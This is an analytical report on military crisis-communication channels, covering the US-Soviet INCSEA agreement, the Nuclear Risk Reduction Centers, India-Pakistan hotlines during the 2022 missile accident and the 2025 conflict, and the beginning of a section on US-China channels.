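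The reviews continued in 1981, 1982 and 1983, and Lehman said after the 1983 review that they had changed behaviour on both sides. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviet navy complained about how American fighters flew up alongside its bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman was speaking in favour of his own navy's arrangement, but he described specific changes, including one the Americans made.

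On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested through the procedure set out in INCSEA. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviet navy to "cut it out", and said the harassment stopped. His account suggests that the protest worked even though relations between the two governments were terrible. It does not show that the protest had to arrive quickly, and no Soviet record is available to confirm why the harassment stopped.

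Participants give two reasons why these private contacts worked. One is that they could admit mistakes. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler quotes Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s and heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The US Navy had a stamp for the meeting papers that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". The other reason is prestige. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the Americans set it apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces.

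Political disputes still interfered at times. In 1985 the American defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed the review from May to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany.

### The Black Sea bumping of 1988

In February 1988 two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped both of them. The Americans were asserting the right of innocent passage, under which a foreign ship may cross a country's territorial sea if it does nothing to threaten that country. The Soviet government did not accept that warships had this right there, and INCSEA did not settle the dispute because it covered only the high seas.

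The American and Soviet ships were close enough to collide, so their captains did not need a faster line between Washington and Moscow. Each government understood what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether it was legal. Better signals would not have helped much either, because the Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose.

The annual review did help afterwards, because it let naval officers speak frankly about the problem. That summer a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". McKinney reports that the senior American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. But the two governments had to resolve the problem, which they did in September 1989 at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States implicitly accepted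 that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

### The record since 2014

*Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that close encounters became more common in European waters after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. NATO navies also increased their activity near Russia, so incidents may have risen partly because the two sides met more often. But some of the incidents were plainly reckless. In April 2016, Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once coming within an estimated 30 feet (Stars and Stripes, 2016). They flew low enough to leave wakes in the water.

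In June the two navies held their annual review and reaffirmed the agreement. The following February an Su-24 passed within 200 yards of another American destroyer, the *Porter*, in the Black Sea, at more than 500 knots. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Lehman had said in 1983 that a complaint at one review could end a practice before the next, but the close passes continued after the June review.

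Moss thinks Washington may have missed a message from Moscow. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet complained that INCSEA set no minimum distances, and in 2017 a deputy foreign minister named it as an agreement the two countries could update. *The US Navy is ready to discuss updating the agreement* (Kirsanov, 2021) reports that the head of the US Navy, Admiral Michael Gilday, said in April 2021 that he was open to the idea. A fixed minimum distance would make violations easier to prove. But pilots who flew within 30 feet of a destroyer had already ignored a rule requiring "the greatest caution and prudence", so a minimum distance might not have restrained them either.

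The two navies also have much less privacy now, because crews film close passes and their governments publish the footage. Winkler notes that an opposing commander may first learn of an incident from social media, which makes it harder for an admiral to admit that his pilot was at fault.

The navies met every summer from 2016 to 2019 and skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) still listed aircraft intercepts among the subjects. The latest review on public record took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). In February 2026, the two governments agreed to restore a military dialogue between the American commander in Europe and the chief of the Russian general staff (gCaptain, 2026). That dialogue is separate from the naval reviews.

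Other countries have copied the agreement. By 2016 there were eleven such agreements, most of them between Russia and individual NATO members. In September 2026 Norway planned to consult Russia about incidents at sea before the end of the year, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Norway Intends to Discuss Safety at Sea with Russia* (2026). The Russian broadcaster RT (2026) reported that a few days later the Russian embassy in Oslo said it had received no such proposal. China and the United States have a similar arrangement, and their officers held its annual session in Shanghai in November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

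### Which part of the agreement worked

Fast communication between the capitals is the least plausible explanation for any improvement, because INCSEA provided very little of it. The changes that Lehman described did not come until an annual meeting. The protest over the *Harlan County* went through the attaché within days, but the incidents continued.

The ship-to-ship signals are a better candidate for a fast channel that improved outcomes. They work quickly when ships have only seconds to react, and navies in the Pacific later adopted a similar code. But their effect is hard to prove, because a collision avoided by signalling leaves almost no evidence.

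The agreement's rules probably mattered more than its communication channel. Captains knew in advance what the other side would regard as dangerous, and both navies had a common standard for complaints. Before 1972, if an American admiral objected that a Soviet ship had come too close, a Soviet admiral could answer that the sea was open to everyone. Afterwards, they could discuss whether the manoeuvre had broken a specific article.

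The annual review has the strongest claim to having improved outcomes, though it would have had little to review without the rules. It is the part of the agreement for which participants describe specific changes in conduct, on both sides and in good and bad political years. Fearon's exception for states that can build reputations with each other may explain why, since the two navies met constantly at sea and every year at the review. An admiral who broke a promise in May would have to explain himself to the same people the following spring. That gave him a reason to keep his promises only as long as his own government wanted its ships and pilots to behave. It did not want this off Crimea in 1988, and may not have in the Baltic in 2016.

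## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Unlike INCSEA, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) have a fast link between the capitals, but they use it mostly for routine messages. The people who first proposed the centers wanted something more ambitious.

### From crisis centre to notification office

In their 1984 study *Beyond the Hotline*, negotiation scholar William Ury and political scientist Richard Smoke suggested that Americans and Soviets jointly staff a crisis-control centre. Officials from the two countries would get to know each other before an emergency and could then work through confusing events together. Miller traces the NRRCs to this idea, which Ury developed further in 1985.

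Senators John Warner, who had negotiated INCSEA, and Sam Nunn led a working group with similar aims. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes its 1983 interim report. The group wanted centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Their staffs would explain actions that the other side could misread, stay in contact if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and discuss each country's nuclear doctrine and forces. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in 1985 to start expert talks.

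Accounts differ on who dropped the crisis role. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. According to CIA reports from the talks, however, the American delegates suggested several roles, including notices of military exercises, and the Soviet delegates insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. Critics in Washington feared that a joint centre would help Soviet espionage and disinformation, and that its staff would get in the way of leaders who already had the Hotline. Even Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, supporters of the idea who belonged to the senators' group, wrote in 1986 that most of the centres' work would be technical and would take place before any crisis.

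Under the agreement of 15 September 1987, each government runs its own office, the American one in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. The agreement required the centres to carry only the missile-launch notices that two older agreements, one of them INCSEA, already called for. It also let either side send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, which is the only part of the crisis role that remains.

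The two countries later came closer to Ury and Smoke's idea. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado to watch for missile launches, in case the date change caused computer errors. That June the two presidents agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, but it never opened.

### How a launch notice works

Russia tested its new Sarmat intercontinental missile in May 2026, and the Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. A May 1988 agreement on launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles sets the rules for such notices.

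| Stage | What happens under the 1988 agreement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Russia plans to launch a missile of either type |
| Content | The Russian centre states the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area |
| Deadline | It sends the notice at least 24 hours ahead, and the notice then covers four days |
| Transmission | The message goes over the centres' own link, which operators test every two hours |
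| Translation | An officer at the American centre puts it into English |
| Relay | The American centre passes it to the government agencies that need it |

For a submarine launch, the sender has to name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position.

Any agreed format saves drafting and interpretation. A launch notice also removes the delay of detection, because the sender is reporting its own plan. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that the notices are in effect authorised in advance, so nobody has to ask a superior whether to send one. The notice is given a day ahead, so the speed of the link hardly matters.

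The notice is also easy to believe, because the receiver can check it. If Russia announces one missile from Plesetsk to Kamchatka, the United States can tell within minutes, by satellite and radar, whether that is what Russia launched. A false notice of a single test would not explain dozens of missiles flying towards the United States. However, the arrangement covers only planned launches. For accidents, the two governments still have the coded messages of 1976, which they are not known to have used.

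### What the centres send

In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. Its work grew as governments assigned it more agreements, and by the 2010s it handled 13. Its officers translated messages from French, German, Spanish and Italian as well as Russian, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The centre's director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its figures for 2017 to 2022. The table combines messages sent and received.

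| Agreement | Subject | 2017 | 2022 | Total, 2017–22 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 2,207 | 2,073 | 12,892 |
| Vienna Document | Military activity in Europe | 1,643 | 1,597 | 9,342 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | 1,191 | 899 | 6,154 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights | 1,001 | – | 3,230 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 132 | 199 | 864 |
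| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 46 | 180 | 581 |
| Nuclear-testing treaties | Underground explosions | 16 | 16 | 96 |
| Service and miscellaneous | Mostly upkeep of the links | 10 | 12 | 76 |

The three agreements on conventional forces in Europe account for 56 per cent of the centre's roughly 33,300 messages in those years, and New START for 39 per cent. Many of the messages did not involve Moscow. Russia had stopped taking part in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe treaty in 2007, for example, so the messages under that treaty came from other members. The centre also handled 26 messages about cyber security in six years.

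New START, which entered into force in 2011, capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550. Each government had to tell the other when it moved a missile, put one into storage or destroyed a launcher. The two countries had exchanged 19,852 of these notices by 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, and more than 25,000 by early 2023. The centre's figures do not list launch notices separately, but they can only have been a small share, since neither country tests more than a handful of long-range missiles in a typical year.

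### What the notices achieved

The clearest benefit was to verification, and it became easier to see once the notices stopped. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that notices of missiles entering or leaving service had helped officials estimate how many warheads Russia had deployed, and that satellites could not supply all of this information. Without it, officials were still highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024, but they thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. Inspections and data exchanges had also stopped, so the loss of the notices was only part of the reason the estimates became less precise.

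The centres also kept working when relations were bad. Russia sent 891 New START notices in 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, up from 677 the year before. This is good evidence that routine contact can survive a political crisis for a while, perhaps because technical staff can continue without anyone having to decide each day whether to keep talking.

It is harder to say how much the launch notices reduced the risk of a launch being misread. When Vladimir Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces at the start of the invasion, the American government postponed an intercontinental missile test and later cancelled it, although it could have sent the usual notice and gone ahead. Officials evidently did not think a notice would be reassuring enough during a crisis, when reassurance matters most.

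No public document shows that a message between the centres stopped a crisis from becoming a war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have reduced misunderstandings, though Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States and so has reason to think well of them. She and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence of cause and effect, and that the number of messages does not measure risk.

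Their best example is from 11 September 2001. After the terrorist attacks that day, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the alert level that had worried Brezhnev in 1973. The link between the two countries' armed forces, which ran through the Pentagon, was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the NRRC to tell Moscow about the alert, adding that "This is not directed at Russia". The message promptly explained a military step that Moscow could have misread. The Americans had sent no such explanation in 1973.

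But Moscow probably did not need the message to reach the right conclusion. The attacks were on television worldwide, and Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush with an offer of help. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, later recalled that when she told Putin about the alert by telephone, he replied that he already knew and that Russia was standing down its own exercises. He may have learned of it from Armitage's message or from Russian intelligence. Either way, the Americans were also able to reach him by telephone within hours.

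### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked like a missile from an American submarine to Russian early-warning radar operators, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

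Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and nobody has publicly explained why. Russian officials had plenty of time to pass it on, so slow transmission wasn't the cause. The failure occurred in the relay, the last stage in the table above.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the alarm would not have happened if Norway had sent its notice to the Russian NRRC. That is plausible, because the centre belongs to the defence ministry and routinely handles launch notices. But nobody knows how the foreign ministry's copy went astray, so the NRRC might also have failed to get the notice to the right radar station.

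Specialists also disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls ever. In their account, which relies partly on a 1999 book by the former CIA analyst Peter Pry, Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert, and he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals for authorising a launch. Yeltsin, however, said the next day that he had used his briefcase. Some Russians suspected him of exaggerating to distract the public from the war in Chechnya.

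A lone rocket was not obviously harmless, because one warhead exploding high above Russia might have blinded its radars before a larger attack. But Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and saw no launches there. If the Soviet procedure that Podvig described for 1983 was still in force, Russia's leaders would also have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before retaliating. That would make a Russian launch based on one radar track unlikely, although a false alarm that reaches a president is still serious. A notice that arrived would have prevented the alarm, but war would probably have been avoided without one.

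### The cyber message of October 2016

In 2013 the American and Russian governments agreed to also use the NRRCs for questions about cyber incidents. A country that detected an attack apparently coming from the other's territory could ask about it before drawing conclusions. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration reportedly used this channel for a serious dispute for the first time. It complained about Russian interference in the election and told Moscow that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace. Officials described the Russian reply as noncommittal.

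The message was a warning rather than a request for an explanation, since American intelligence agencies had publicly accused Russia three weeks earlier. Presidents had sent several warnings over the Hotline too. The director of the CIA had already warned his Russian counterpart by telephone in August, and Obama had confronted Putin in person at a summit in China in September.

American officials saw no sign that Russia had tampered with the vote count on election day. The warnings may have worked, or Russia may never have intended to tamper with it. Obama credited his conversation in September, not the message of 31 October. By then Russian intelligence had stolen the Democrats' e-mails, and WikiLeaks went on publishing them until the election. Sending the complaint through an office designed for nuclear notices may have made it look more serious, but a faster message could not undo the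 theft, and a denial would have told the Americans nothing new.

### The Oreshnik notice of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried no nuclear warhead. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had sent the United States an automatic warning through the NRRC 30 minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed it had received notice shortly beforehand through "nuclear risk reduction channels". This is the only one of the three episodes in which both governments described the centres' use soon afterwards and agreed on the main facts.

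Peskov also said that Russia had no obligation to give notice, because the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile and the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range ones. The Pentagon said the design was based on the RS-26, which Russia had tested as an intercontinental missile. American sensors might therefore have picked up what looked like a much more dangerous launch, so Russia had a good reason to warn the United States.

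The short notice probably reflects a conflict between safety and secrecy. A full day's warning would have given the United States time to alert Ukraine. Thirty minutes was enough to inform American officers, provided that the centre translated and relayed the message at once, but it left Ukraine very little time to act. This is one of the rare cases in which the centres' speed mattered, because the sender chose to give so little notice.

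Even so, Russia's notice of the launch may not have changed what Washington did. American officials said they had warned Ukraine in the preceding days that Russia might use such a weapon. Satellites would have detected the launch, and the missile's path would soon have shown that it was heading for Ukraine. The notice took almost no effort and reduced a small risk of a very bad mistake. But although it was meant to build confidence, it also made it safer for Russia to frighten Ukraine and its allies with a missile built to carry nuclear weapons.

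### After New START

Russia suspended New START on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending the treaty's notices the same day. It linked its return to the end of American support for Ukraine. The United States kept sending its own notices for three months to encourage Russia to resume, but Russia did not. On 1 June the United States began to withhold its notices too, including updates on the status and location of missiles and launchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* lists the other American countermeasures, including withholding technical data from missile tests.

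| Exchange | After the 2023 suspension | After New START expired in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices about treaty-limited weapons | Russia stopped in February, the United States in June | No treaty in force requires them |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | Both sides stopped in March | No treaty in force requires them |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued as of August 2026 |
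| Test and maintenance messages | Continued | Launch notices suggest that the link still works |

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep announcing launches. He treated the practice as part of the treaty, but the separate 1988 agreement on launch notifications did not expire with it. The Sarmat notice in May showed that Russia was still following the 1988 agreement.

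In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries asked all governments to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, including the launch site, class of missile and direction, according to *The US and 40 Countries Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). According to RT, the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound but said that Russia already exchanged such notices with the United States.

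The notices that once supported verification have not resumed. Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said in February that he knew of no informal deal to keep observing the expired limits, RFE/RL reported. The State Department has since judged that Russia's deployed warheads "likely exceeded" those limits at the end of 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for doing this, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2023 Gottemoeller and Zhukov had suggested that Britain, France and China set up their own centres, beginning with launch notices. Others have since proposed similar offices for AI incidents.

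## India and Pakistan: military hotlines, an accidental missile and the 2025 conflict

India and Pakistan notify each other of some missile tests, as the United States and Russia do, and their armies can contact each other at any time. Both countries have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998, and a missile fired from one can reach the other within minutes.

| Channel | Who answers | What it covers |
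|---|---|---|
| DGMO line | The two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) or their staff | Firing and other military incidents, with routine weekly contact |
| Foreign secretaries' line, agreed in 2004 | The top civil servants in the two foreign ministries | Misunderstandings about nuclear matters |
| Agreement on ballistic missile tests, 2005 | The foreign ministries and embassies | Planned tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, at least three days ahead |

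Most hotline communication between India and Pakistan goes through the line between their directors general of military operations (DGMOs). Miller cites a description of the foreign ministries' line as moribund, and there is no known report of anyone using it during the 2022 missile accident or the 2025 fighting.

### The ceasefire of February 2021

In 2003 the two armies agreed to stop firing across the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, but the truce later broke down. On 25 February 2021 they announced that their DGMOs had talked over the hotline and agreed to observe the truce strictly. India had counted 5,133 Pakistani violations in 2020, and Pakistan had counted 3,097 Indian ones. Each government counts only the other's firing and uses its own definition, so the totals are not comparable. But India's count fell from 658 in January and February 2021 to six in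 the next four months, a drop too large to be explained by counting methods.

The line itself cannot explain this drop, because it was also working in 2020, when India counted more violations than in any other year since the 2003 truce. The DGMOs had made almost the same promise over the line in May 2018, but India's count rose from 2,140 violations that year to 3,479 the next.

By 2021, the governments' priorities had changed. Indian troops had been facing Chinese troops in the Himalayas since the previous spring, so India had a reason to reduce fighting with Pakistan. Indian and Pakistani officials had also reportedly met in secret, and the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington later said his country had helped bring about the truce. The DGMOs therefore probably announced a decision their governments had already made. The hotline may have helped the truce last by letting officers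 discuss a stray shot before anyone returned fire, but no public record shows how often this happened.

### The accidental missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, damaged some property and hurt nobody.

| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. | Pakistani air defences detect the missile over India |
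| 9 March, 6:50 p.m. | It crashes near Mian Channu, in Pakistani Punjab |
| 10 March, evening | Pakistan's military reveals the incident and asks India to explain |
| 11 March, evening | India says publicly that it fired the missile by accident |
| 12 March | Pakistan demands a joint investigation |
| 23 August | India announces the dismissal of three officers |

India's explanation came about two days after the launch. BNN Bloomberg (2022), citing unnamed officials, reported that India did not use the direct line between the two armies. Unnamed Indian sources claimed that their government had told Pakistan before the press conference of 10 March. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, disputes this in *The missile incident and Indian misinformation*. It points out that no official Indian statement mentions such a message, and that Pakistani officials said they had received nothing by the hotline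 or any other route.

The 2005 agreement did not require India to notify Pakistan of the launch, because it covers only ballistic missiles. The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* (2022) notes that the two countries had no equivalent for cruise missiles. Adding cruise missiles to the agreement would not have helped, because it requires three days' notice, which is impossible for an accidental launch. A separate 2007 agreement requires the two governments to report accidents involving nuclear weapons immediately. It did not cover this launch, but India could still have telephoned Pakistan.

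A call from one DGMO to the other would have taken minutes, so almost the entire delay came before transmission, while Indian officials established what had happened and decided what to admit. Their eventual statement was also not quite accurate. It blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), but the Indian inquiry later blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, argues that details India later gave to a court in Delhi rule out an accident and suggest either carelessness or intent. Carelessness would still make the launch unintended, but the changing explanation gave Pakistan a reason for doubt.

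Pakistan did not retaliate, even though India had given no explanation. According to BNN Bloomberg's sources, Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but stopped because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. India had fired only one missile, which did not explode or hit anything military, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Pakistan's leaders seem to have learned more from the missile itself than from India's silence over a working hotline, though such silence can look suspicious.

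The accident is close to a direct test of crisis channels, and the result is awkward for both supporters and sceptics. The governments avoided a clash without using the line, so it was not necessary. But if Pakistan really was preparing to fire, an early call could have removed a danger that instead depended on one hurried assessment. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the Indian government told the Delhi High Court the risk was serious, although it was defending its dismissal of an officer at the time and had a motive to stress the danger.

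India relied on its own inquiry, but it could have made its account more credible by accepting the joint investigation, in which Pakistani experts could have examined the evidence. India later dismissed three officers, which was a more credible signal than a statement, but it did so more than five months after Pakistan had decided not to retaliate.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, and the two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery.

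| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, after the first strikes | India's DGMO contacts his Pakistani counterpart, who declines to talk |
| 9 May | The American vice president warns India of a large Pakistani attack |
| 10 May, early morning | India strikes Pakistani air bases |
| 10 May, about 10 a.m. | Pakistan asks to talk, according to India's former defence chief |
| 10 May, 3:35 p.m. | The DGMOs speak and agree on a ceasefire |
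| 10 May, 5 p.m. | The ceasefire takes effect |
| 10 May, evening | Each side accuses the other of breaking it |

The fighting had lasted 87 or 88 hours, by different counts, when it reached 5 p.m. on 10 May, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that around 70 people died and that the two countries fired missiles deeper into each other's territory than at any time since both acquired nuclear weapons.

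The first contact between the DGMOs failed. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of parliament that India informed Pakistan of the strikes only after carrying them out, according to The Week's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025). Indian sources cited in ThePrint's *Op Sindoor* said Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the request of Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian DGMO, and warned that a severe response was inevitable. The message arrived before Pakistan launched its main retaliation, so speed was not the problem. Pakistan knew who had attacked it, and India was saying publicly that it had deliberately spared military targets. But Pakistan said the strikes had killed 40 civilians, and it wanted to hit back.

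Misperception did play some part. The Stimson paper concludes that both governments tried to limit the fighting, but that each was sometimes surprised by the other and probably mistook some proportionate responses for escalation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), based on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, argues that both sides thought they could control escalation and therefore took greater risks with conventional weapons. More conversation between the DGMOs might have corrected particular misreadings, but it could also have strengthened this confidence.

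### Waiting for the call on 10 May

Ghai said at a briefing that his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, had sent a hotline message that morning asking whether he was willing to talk. NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'* quotes Ghai as saying that they spoke at 3:35 p.m. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, later put Pakistan's first approach at about 10 a.m. If Chauhan is right, Pakistan waited about five and a half hours to talk, and the DGMOs then agreed on a ceasefire and put it into effect in less than an hour and a half.

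Some of this delay may have been technical. India's foreign ministry said that Pakistan had trouble connecting to the hotline, and that its embassy in New Delhi requested the call at 12:37 p.m. But India also chose to wait. Chauhan said in August 2026 that after Pakistan's approach, the air force chief asked him whether to still strike the Sargodha air base. He said he answered "Go ahead" and requested two more targets. Brut's *Operation Sindoor* also quotes him as saying that India wanted to deliver the last strike. Pakistan's request reached India quickly, and may have prompted it to attack while it still could.

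The order of events matters because Indian officials say their strikes forced Pakistan to ask for a ceasefire. ThePrint's sources said in 2025 that Pakistan called after India had hit several bases, including Sargodha and Bholari. In Chauhan's account, India hit those two after the call, so those strikes cannot have prompted it, although India had attacked other bases earlier.

Chauhan also gave a different reason for the request, saying that Pakistan believed its strikes had achieved their intended effect, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). The Stimson paper found that Pakistan did almost no visible damage to Indian military sites after 7 May, though Indian officials acknowledged some damage at four of them. If Chauhan is right, a misperception helped to end the fighting, and an accurate report of the damage might have prolonged it.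 Pakistan does not accept his version, and as an Indian general, he has an obvious interest in claiming that Pakistan's attacks failed.

### Who arranged the ceasefire

| | India | Pakistan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Pakistan, through its DGMO | India, after its strikes of 7 May | Both agreed after American diplomacy |
| Role of other countries | They reported that Pakistan was ready to stop | Saudi Arabia and Turkey helped, as well as the United States | Washington mediated |
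| Terms | Stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air | An immediate ceasefire | An immediate ceasefire, then wider talks at a neutral site |

President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, also credited Saudi Arabia and Turkey, according to MPR News' *India and Pakistan agree to a ceasefire in US-mediated talks* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President JD Vance had spent 48 hours in contact with leaders on both sides. Indian officials said the two countries had worked out the ceasefire directly and had not agreed to talks on anything else, according to India Writes' *India Pakistan defuse tensions announce ceasefire*. The Pakistani military's spokesman said India had asked first and Pakistan had answered only after retaliating. His account partly fits the Indian sources' admission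 that Ghai wanted to talk on 7 May, though Ghai may have wanted only to explain the strikes.

The governments' accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Jaishankar told parliament that foreign governments telephoned on 10 May to say that Pakistan was ready to stop. India answered that the request had to come through the DGMOs, according to The Week's *At no stage in conversation with US was there any linkage* (2025). Other governments therefore passed on at least some of the news that a ceasefire was possible, and the DGMOs made it official. India has long rejected outside mediation in its disputes with Pakistan, and it could describe a ceasefire agreed in a call between two officers as bilateral.

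The Stimson paper says that the United States played a major part, especially in the final hours, and that no other intermediary was as effective. Shaukat gives more credit to the direct line, calling it the one confidence-building measure that held while others broke down. Without the line, the two governments could still have reached each other through Washington, so they would probably have stopped fighting anyway, perhaps later. But the DGMOs were well placed to settle the exact hour of the ceasefire and give the orders, which no American official could do.

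Explosions in two cities in Indian-administered Kashmir ended the quiet within hours. On 11 May Ghai sent a hotline message complaining of violations and threatening to respond "fiercely and punitively" to any more, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The following night was calm. Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025) reports that the two officers spoke again on 12 May. The threat may have prevented further violations, or the order to stop may have taken a few hours to reach every unit.

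The fighting also led to an accident that does not seem to have been dealt with over the hotline. Chauhan said in August 2026 that an Indian drone looking for radars near Sargodha may have come down on Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Indian Air Force had denied hitting the hills in May 2025. If its officers did not yet know about the drone, they could not have explained it to Pakistan over any hotline. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, a commentary by Sushant Singh, argues that such missteps show how easily the conflict could have escalated inadvertently.

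### The channels in 2026

The ceasefire has mostly held. Troops exchanged fire for about two hours on the night of 17 July 2026 in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control. The Russian broadcaster Vesti, citing India's NDTV, called this the first major breach since May 2025, after several smaller ones. Indian officials said their soldiers had fired at suspected infiltrators, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir*. Neither government has said whether the DGMOs discussed it.

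India and Pakistan still have no publicly known agreement that requires either to report a stray cruise missile, a gap that the 2022 accident exposed. The gap has become more dangerous because an accident would now be harder to believe. In 2022 India had never attacked Pakistan with a cruise missile, but in May 2025 it did so with the BrahMos, the same type that had gone astray.

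## The United States and China: lines that went unanswered

Senior Indian and Pakistani officers could reach each other in May 2025, even when one of them refused to talk. American officials who tried to contact Beijing in an emergency have often received no reply or a refusal. The two governments have set up at least six channels since 1998, so a shortage of channels does not explain this.

| Year | Channel | Who talks | How contact starts |
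|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Leaders' telephone line | The two presidents | One side requests a call and the other accepts |
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Naval, air force and defence officials | The two sides hold scheduled meetings, and special ones if both agree |
| 2008 | Defence telephone link | Defence ministers and other senior officials | One ministry requests a call and the other accepts |
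| 2014 | Two memoranda, on encounters at sea and in the air and on notice of major military activities | Crews for encounters, ministries for notices | Crews use radio or signals on the spot, and ministries send notices voluntarily |
| 2015 | Cyber line | Law-enforcement and security officials | One side calls when its request for help with a cyber case has stalled |
| 2017 | Joint staff dialogue | Three-star officers | The two staffs arrange meetings and calls |

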